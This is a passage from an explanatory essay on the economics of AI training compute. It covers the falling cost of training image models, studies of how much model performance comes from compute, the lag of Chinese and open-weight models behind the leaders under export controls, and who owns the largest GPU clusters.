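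Masking reduces the compute needed per picture. PixArt-α and MicroDiT are transformers, networks that cut the latent into patches and process them as a sequence, using compute roughly proportional to the number of patches. A 256-pixel picture gives 256 patches. For most of the training, Sehwag's team hid three-quarters of them at random, which left 64. Dropping that many does serious damage if the network never sees most of the picture, so they first ran all the patches through a small extra network, the patch-mixer, which spreads information among them. The remaining 64 then contain some information about the rest. Short periods of training without masking followed. In a small-scale test at equal compute, masking three-quarters of the patches was only modestly better than using a smaller network that saw all of them, with an FID of 6.96 against 7.09. When they hid seven-eighths, the smaller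 network did better.

Another technique aligns the diffusion model with pretrained image features. A diffusion model has to learn what objects look like before it can draw them, but other networks have already learned this. DINOv2, which Meta trained to analyse images, turns a picture into a list of numbers that reflect its contents. During training, engineers add a second term to the error, which penalises the diffusion model when its internal numbers for a noisy picture differ from DINOv2's numbers for the clean one. Photoroom used this method for its 1024-pixel model. DINOv2 is needed only in training, so it adds no computation when the model later generates pictures.

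Lower numerical precision means storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the memory they take and speeds up the arithmetic. Stable Diffusion's engineers could already do this for most of the network, but they normally kept some layers that hold the numbers within a stable range at 32 bits. Patel and colleagues switched these layers to 16 bits as well and found that the error fell exactly as before. They also ran the autoencoder and CLIP over the training set once, in advance, instead of at every pass. Both changes freed memory, so each GPU could process 16 pictures at a time instead of eight. All their improvements together made training 2.7 times as fast.

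Newer chips shortened training runs more than they reduced their cost. H100s were 2.5 times as fast as A100s, but Sehwag and colleagues assumed they were also 2.5 times as expensive, at $30 an hour for eight H100s and $12 for eight A100s. Falling rental prices for older chips did reduce costs. At $1.50 per A100-hour, instead of the $4 Mostaque used, the original Stable Diffusion run would have cost $225,000.

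Much of the rest of the saving comes from reusing models that others had already trained. PixArt-α started from a network trained on ImageNet, and when Chen's team trained it without this start, its pictures came out distorted. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that the earlier network had trained for 7 million steps. It also found that a PixArt-style network with 0.9 billion parameters performed slightly worse than Stable Diffusion 2's after the same number of steps, so PixArt-α's design alone does not explain its low cost. MicroDiT used an autoencoder and a text encoder that others had trained, and 15 million of its 37 million training images were made by image generators. Adding those synthetic images barely changed its FID and left its GenEval score the same. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o compared pictures from the versions trained with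 and without them on a large set of prompts, it picked the version trained with them 63% of the time and the other 21%.

The low prices are real, because a newcomer today can download these components for free. But nobody could have trained MicroDiT for $1,890 in 2022, even with perfect knowledge of the method, because some of the models it depends on did not exist yet. Cheap training of less advanced models relies on developers further ahead having spent a lot and then given the results away.

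### What the leading models use

Over the same period, some developers were training image models with far more compute. Chen and colleagues list 60,000 A100-days for RAPHAEL, an image generator from 2023, nearly ten times Stable Diffusion's total, and put the cost at about $3 million. RAPHAEL's FID was 6.61, only slightly better than the 7.32 that PixArt-α achieved with an eightieth of the compute. Either extra compute was improving the images very little by then, or FID could no longer measure the improvement. The doubts about FID give the second explanation considerable weight.

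The evidence for figures like these is often weak. Chen's and Sehwag's teams both list about 41,667 A100-days for DALL-E 2, which is one million A100-hours, the number Mostaque guessed on Twitter. For Imagen, Chen's team took a figure of 7,132 A100-days from an earlier paper. If that is right, Imagen took only 14% more compute to train than Stable Diffusion.

Video models need much more computing power than image models because they have to produce many frames that fit together. Meta trained Movie Gen, its 2024 video generator, on up to about 6,100 H100s, according to *Decentralized Diffusion Models* (McAllister, Tancik and colleagues, 2025). At 2.5 A100s per H100, a cluster of that size could complete the Stable Diffusion training run in about ten hours. The number of chips gives only a rough idea of the total computation, which also depends on how long Meta used the whole cluster.

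There appear to be no public figures for the training compute of the strongest image generators of 2026, such as Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3.1 Image. This secrecy is part of a wider change that was already visible in 2023, when Pilz, Heim and Brown noted in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details such as a model's architecture and compute.

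### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted to explain how training could become so much cheaper without the largest developers losing their lead. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware converts the money into compute, and algorithms convert the compute into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance those operations yield. Both improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance requires less money each year, so more groups can reach it (the access effect). The same money also yields better performance each year (the performance effect). The largest investors benefit from this too, so they are usually the first to reach new levels of performance.

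Suppose three developers can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on a training run, and a dollar buys ten times as much effective compute each year. If a capability costs $1 billion today, the richest developer can afford it after one year, the middle one after three and the poorest after five. By then, the richest can afford 10,000 times the effective compute that the capability requires. All three have gained access to it, but the hundredfold gaps in how much compute they can afford remain.

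This example holds budgets constant, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have raised theirs much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms to themselves. Other factors help smaller developers catch up. A developer who publishes a model's parameters lets others skip the training altogether. Leaders also gain little from bigger budgets once performance nears a ceiling, as it did when programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

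The access effect is clear in image models. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, which together would cut costs about thirteenfold in two years. GPU training time alone fell 118-fold between Stable Diffusion and MicroDiT, which came slightly less than two years later. Stable Diffusion's training recipe was probably far from efficient, and later teams could borrow more from earlier work.

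Lower training costs also let researchers train many models for a single study. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studies how unsafe training images affect a model's output, trained 21 text-to-image models in about 2,581 H100-hours. Even if each H100-hour is counted as 2.5 A100-hours, all 21 together took less than a twentieth of Stable Diffusion's GPU time. *MiniDog* (2026), a set of teaching materials, lets students train a model that generates pictures of dogs in about an hour on four gaming cards.

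The performance effect is harder to test, though the GenEval scores are consistent with it. In 2024, MicroDiT scored 0.46, roughly matching the Stable Diffusion of 2022, but the table in Sehwag's paper already had DALL-E 3 at 0.67 and Stable Diffusion 3 at 0.68. These scores do not show that compute put the leaders ahead. OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 was largely about better captions, the same improvement that made PixArt-α cheap to train.

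Later results suggest that scores on GenEval, at least, are nearly at their maximum. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites a method that raised the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model, to 0.95 with about 90 H100-hours of further training. An earlier attempt to raise the model's score took about 2,000 GPU-hours on the A800, a close relative of the A100. In both cases the training rewarded the model for getting this kind of prompt right, so a score of 0.95 does not make it better than DALL-E 3 in general. It does show that a small group can cheaply improve a particular skill once somebody else has paid for the original training.

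The quality of still images may also be approaching a practical ceiling, if most users can no longer see much difference between the best models. This would help explain how a firm as small as Black Forest Labs can compete with Google. The money Black Forest Labs has raised is another explanation, and the two are hard to separate without knowing what either company spends on training. Video quality is further from any ceiling, and a large cluster is probably a greater advantage there.

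### The price of running a model

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the cost of running models, so it is not evidence about training costs. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

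These are prices for running finished language models. Stable Diffusion's GPU time for training fell at a similar rate, about 12-fold a year up to MicroDiT, but the two figures measure different things and the similarity may well be a coincidence. Falling prices affect users much as the access effect does, by making something that only a few could afford cheap for everyone. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than greater efficiency.

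Other measures show much smaller declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted them for model quality, and found that they halved in a year. The cost per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before answering and so use more tokens. Zhu tracked the market more broadly than Roodman and Bye, who followed the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, a method that favours large declines.

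Even the fastest of these declines does not make the best models cheaper to build. A developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, so the price of using AI can fall while the cost of building the best models rises.

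## How much of a model's performance comes from compute

Developers of image models publish too little about training for anyone to measure how much of a model's quality comes from compute. Language models are better documented. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning techniques of their own that get more out of the same compute, or simply use more compute.

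They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, they converted each score *y* into log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), which have no upper limit. They then fitted this formula to the data:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

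Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, the rule from the first section. The period effect is the same for all models released within roughly the same year and represents progress shared across the field. The developer effect represents what a company does better or worse across all its models. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

The 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A score of 30% would rise to about 49%, and one of 80% to about 90%.

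The other effects can also be expressed in terms of compute. Shared progress raised the log-odds by 0.69 over the whole span of the data, the same gain as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. A developer in late 2024 therefore needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than one in early 2023. Developer effects varied more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient companies, got about 61 times as much. Models from the same company also differed. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

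Together these gains greatly reduced the compute needed for modest performance, which is another example of the access effect. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally. If small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

### A third of the variation, but most of the frontier

Mertens and colleagues estimated how much each factor explained by adding the factors to the formula in every possible order and averaging the improvement in fit from each one. Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Developer effects explained 14 to 18%. Nearly half of the variation across all models remained unexplained.

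They also broke down the scores of the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the top model of the first period, with 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the top model of the last period, with 85%, and they estimate that it used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
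| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. In a related calculation, compute's share of performance was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as 80 to 90% at the frontier.

The 32% and the 88% are compatible because they measure different things. The 32% concerns why any two models in the collection differ, and many of these models are adapted versions of the same base model. The researchers had training data sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the entries, and usually gave each version the figure for its base. Two versions of one base are then recorded as having the same compute, so compute cannot explain why one does better. The 88% concerns why one extreme model, GPT-4.5, scores as it does. It had so much compute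 that ordinary differences in technique mattered little by comparison.

### Weak points in the estimate

The frontier result is based on very few models, and their compute is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose nothing. Their figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch's records. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute in the table would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, but it would still be the largest.

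A second check, which leaves out the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, is less reassuring. The top model of the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, at 73%. Mertens and colleagues put its training at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and report that compute still dominates. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives only 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3. The larger figure probably counts all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. On Epoch AI's figure, compute grew about fivefold from Llama 2 to V3 instead of eightyfold, and at 0.79 per tenfold increase it would explain less than a third of the improvement. The published breakdown for this pair also contains an error, since its parts add up to 1.2 but the listed total is 2.5.

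The effect of compute was also weaker among large models. For the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47, against 1.10 for the smaller half. With an effect of 0.47, compute would explain about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Secret sauce would matter most at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the estimates for these companies are so imprecise that their true advantage over small developers could be zero.

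Even a precise correlation would not prove that compute decides who leads. The formula counts only the run that produced the finished model. It leaves out failed experiments, later training by trial and error, and the compute behind any stronger model used as a teacher. According to Epoch AI, experiments account for most of AI labs' compute spending. If a company finds its efficient methods through experiments, part of its "secret sauce" came from compute, and the study understates how much compute matters.

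Money could bias the result the other way. Rich companies buy talent as well as chips, and Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. The developer effects account for a team that is always better than its rivals, but not for one that improves as its budget grows, so some of that improvement would show up as an effect of compute.

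The data also end just as training was changing. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they could not count the compute used for that reasoning. When they included these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Among newer models, scores don't consistently rise with compute. The scores below are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests into one number. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

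| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute. So a bigger training run does not guarantee a better model. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 scored very well for their compute, but they came out about half a year after Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 154.

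### The argument that models will converge

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers might eventually catch up if each extra unit of compute brings less improvement than the one before. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. Thompson also co-wrote the "secret sauce" study.

Their argument starts from an empirical formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

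loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is the training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute can get below the 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. The meek developer spends $1,000 on every model, which at the start buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader starts with the same budget but raises it 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

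With these numbers, the gap in loss widens to 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap is only 0.09. After twenty it is about 0.01. The gap shrinks because the leader is already close to the floor and has little left to gain, while the meek developer is still approaching it. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap keeps growing for about ten years.

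The evidence in the paper is mixed. Among commercial models within a fixed low price range, the best MMLU-Pro score moved closer to the best score overall. But this comparison uses the price of running a model, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute. The gap then looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They also doubted that their model would hold for systems that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, because those systems are no longer limited to imitating a fixed body of human text.

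A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that any measure of performance with an upper limit, such as a test score, must eventually converge, provided that the meek developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. A well-behaved measure without a limit, such as the length of task that a model can complete, converges only if it grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is extremely slow.

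Two models can be close in their accuracy on single steps and still differ greatly in the length of job they can finish. Suppose that a small model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a large one 99.9%. They differ by less than one percentage point on a single step. But if every step has to succeed, the small model has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step job, and the large one has the same chance of finishing a 693-step job. The difference hardly matters for short answers, but it is decisive for an agent that has to work unattended for a week. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. By the same formula, the tenfold reduction in this example would take nearly three million times as much.

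The convergence argument also assumes that everybody gets the same algorithmic progress. The large developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' data contradict this. Fogelson and colleagues reply that secrecy would slow convergence but not prevent it, as long as some progress is shared. That may be right in the long run, but their result doesn't show when convergence would happen, and even on measures that converge, the gap grows first.

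All of this is consistent with compute deciding who leads, since a developer with a small lead is still ahead. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that where only the best model is rewarded, the reward can go to the biggest spender indefinitely. If the argument is correct, the value of the lead is limited. They give the example of chess, where stronger engines still beat weaker ones, but a cheap smartphone can defeat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need the best engine.

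### Chinese developers under chip controls

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers offer a partial test of what skilled teams can do when compute is scarce. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

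Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and several groups have measured how far they trail the best closed models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average lag in the first months of 2026 was four months, or 8 points, which Epoch AI says is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished, and found a longer lag of about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months.

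*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows a similar pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

| Comparison | Lag | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | 3 months | October 2025 |
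| Open-weight and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier (CAISI) | 8 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, describes a cycle in which the gap opens with each new method and closes as others copy it. The firm's combined score from four tests was 39.9 for Llama 2 70B and 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the scores were 94.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o, but reasoning models had already begun to open a new gap.

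In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of text models. UK AISI and CAISI, government testers in Britain and the United States, soon published a less favourable comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. UK AISI nevertheless thinks that open models are catching up in cyber capabilities. It estimated their lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to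 the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Decoder reported that the lag was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

If the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates suggest, a lab with a tenth of their compute and equally good methods should be roughly ten months behind. A lag of four to eight months corresponds to a 2.4-fold to 6-fold deficit in effective compute. By this estimate, Chinese labs make up for part of a tenfold compute shortage, but not all of it. However, the growth rates come from older data, and the true compute gap for the newest models is unknown.

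Epoch AI reached much the same view by asking how a lab with little compute could compensate. It might invent better algorithms, but labs with more compute can run more experiments and copy whatever it publishes. It might copy the leaders, but that takes time, and a new training run may take another three months. It might also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI guessed that distillation saves several times the compute, though probably less than tenfold. One piece of evidence was Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly through distillation. A lab that relies on distillation needs someone else to have trained the stronger model first, so its success is poor evidence that large clusters are unnecessary.

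Some restricted chips have also got past the export controls. American officials say that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented more computing abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with banned B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If the American account is right, Kimi K3 shows what a Chinese lab can do with restricted chips, and is weaker evidence of how it would do without them.

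On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began requiring licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres abroad. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company said it expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

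Z.AI's delay is hard to attribute to chip controls alone, because one of The Business Times' sources blamed it partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation. Chip controls and these defences are tightening at the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate. Moonshot's forecast is more specific to compute, but it is only a prediction from anonymous sources. If each release were still as close to the frontier on its first day, doubling the time between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The lag would grow further if the models were also weaker. Fogelson and colleagues expect chip controls to cause this kind of delay wherever performance has a ceiling, and a lasting gap only where it has none.

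## Who holds the large clusters and how others get time on them

A few very rich companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. American export rules allow a German university or a Californian start-up to buy the best Nvidia chips, but such buyers usually lack the money.

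These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, which express different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. An A100 counts as slightly less than a third of an H100. The ownership figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

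The companies that own the most chips don't always build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence range |
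|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. Roughly half of it went to serving users in 2025, so much less was available for research and training than the total in the table.

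Together the five developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were running worldwide, so more than 60% of the world's AI compute went to other uses, such as choosing advertisements or serving other cloud customers. An outsider who wants GPUs is therefore bidding against many other businesses as well as the leading labs.

Governments and universities once owned a much larger share of the computing power in large clusters. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 among the clusters Epoch AI has catalogued. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. Epoch AI put the United States' share of cluster performance at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15%. These shares come from Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* database, which covered only 10–20% of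 the world's cluster performance in March 2025, though Epoch AI thinks the overall distribution is about right. Epoch AI no longer maintains the database.

A newer list from Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres, most of them American. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has the power of just over a million. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in China reached the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026, when the largest American site had 470,000.

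### Where the Stable Diffusion cluster would rank now

Ezra-1, the cluster of 4,000 A100s that Stability AI rented, has about as much computing power as 1,300 H100s. In July 2022 it ranked 16th in Epoch AI's records, with 16% of the computing power of the largest cluster, which Microsoft had built for GPT-4. An equally powerful cluster in the United Arab Emirates ranked 88th when it entered the records in October 2024, with about 1% of the computing power of the largest. Colossus 2 is now more than 1,100 times as powerful as Ezra-1.

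The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists large GPU fleets by operator as of October 2026. Four thousand A100s would rank fourth among the A100 fleets, but only because hardly anyone builds with A100s any more. Fleets of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, are a fairer comparison. The index lists 25 in operation, and a fleet of 1,300 H100s would be larger than only two of them. The list is very incomplete, so the true rank would be even lower.

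All 25 fleets could still train Stable Diffusion. The smallest, a Singaporean system with 320 H100s, would need about eight days if an H100 does the work of 2.5 A100s, as Sehwag's team found. In four years, a machine of Ezra-1's size has dropped far out of the top twenty, and dozens of institutions could now repeat the 2022 training run.

Public machines are small next to the largest private ones. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 Hopper chips and Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, while SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 has 200,000. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) notes that national centres publish exact counts but private fleets have to be estimated, so these comparisons are approximate. The US Department of Energy plans to install 110,000 newer Nvidia chips across two systems at its Argonne laboratory. That would be a large increase for public research, but neither system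 has been built yet.

### What universities can still do

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that academic labs produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. They studied 650 notable models, which they defined as highly cited, historically important or the best of their time, and called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. In 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced about 81% of large-scale models. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone.

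Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences. Groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups. The researchers attribute this gap partly to money and partly to a shortage of engineers who can run big clusters. They add that many academics choose questions that need little compute, so some of the gap reflects different interests.

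Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in a later study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They searched 34,828 papers from eight conferences held between 2022 and 2024 and found 6,517 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They used a language model to extract the GPU details and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Compute was correlated with citations and national funding, but not strongly with whether the researchers worked at a university or a company. The median accepted paper used four GPUs.

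The two studies are compatible because Besiroglu's team counted the models that took the most compute to train, while Hao's team counted papers on any aspect of foundation models. Only 13.3% of the papers Hao's team counted were about pre-training, which is the first and most expensive stage of training and the only stage that used significantly more GPUs than the others. Most of the rest adapted or tested models that somebody else had trained, most often Meta's Llama. Four GPUs can be enough for this kind of work, whether at a university or at Google.

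The median paper in Hao and colleagues' study used four GPUs but the average was 46, so a few projects used far more than the others. When they measured compute in operations per second instead of counting GPUs, they also found that industry dominated the top of the range.

Hao's data have large gaps. Only 16.5% of the papers included the number of GPUs used, and among 140 papers whose authors also reported a figure, 46% of the authors gave a higher number than the one in their paper. The link between GPUs and citations doesn't prove that GPUs produce influential work, because well-known groups attract both. The study does show that an academic group can publish at the main conferences with very modest hardware, as long as companies keep releasing models for it to work on.

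By 2024, universities had almost stopped building notable models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites figures showing that industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models and that Epoch AI found none from academia. In a 2024 survey, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

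Allen and Taufer worry just as much about the gap between rich and poor universities. Among American computing departments that award doctorates, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th. Applying for resources also takes staff time. A $293 million federal programme on AI for science, which opened in March 2026, gave applicants about six weeks to meet the first deadline, which favours universities that already have partners and grant-writing staff. Allen and Taufer do not measure how much good research goes undone as a result, and they call for evidence on it.

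### Renting and borrowing a cluster

A group with enough money can rent a large cluster. Reka AI, a start-up that trains its own models, had 2,000 H100s from a single supplier in late 2023, according to Epoch AI's cluster records. At $3.75 per H100-hour, the price Sehwag's team assumed in 2024, renting them would cost about $5.4 million a month. The supplier chooses its customers, but mainly cares whether they can pay. Falcon 180B, a language model from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, was trained on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, according to the same records. That is almost exactly the size of Ezra-1, so by 2023 Stability AI's arrangement was no longer unusual for a customer with rich backers.

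Donated compute costs the user less money but depends on the donor's priorities, as the groups that relied on Stability AI's grants discovered. In 2023 the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up Andromeda, a cluster of 2,512 H100s with about twice the power of Ezra-1, for start-ups in which they had invested. To use it, a founder had to persuade the two men to invest, and in effect gave up part of the company in return. Charities also set conditions. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has a cluster of about a thousand H100s, but it is for AI in biomedicine, so a group that wants to build an image generator cannot use it.

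Partnerships with cloud companies provide far more. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the power of 818,000 H100s, over 600 times that of Ezra-1. State of AI Report lists several other agreements that Anthropic has made:

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud computing, plus up to 1 gigawatt |
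| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, from 2027 |
| SpaceXAI | A lease of over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 |

Two of these suppliers, Google and SpaceXAI, also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. The rent for Colossus 1 is $1.25 billion a month, according to press reports. AMD's agreement includes an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so the chip supplier also becomes a part-owner. Smaller firms have cloud deals too. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, uses CoreWeave. But cloud companies choose their partners, and they have little reason to offer terms like Anthropic's to a group without a promising product.

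### Public supercomputers

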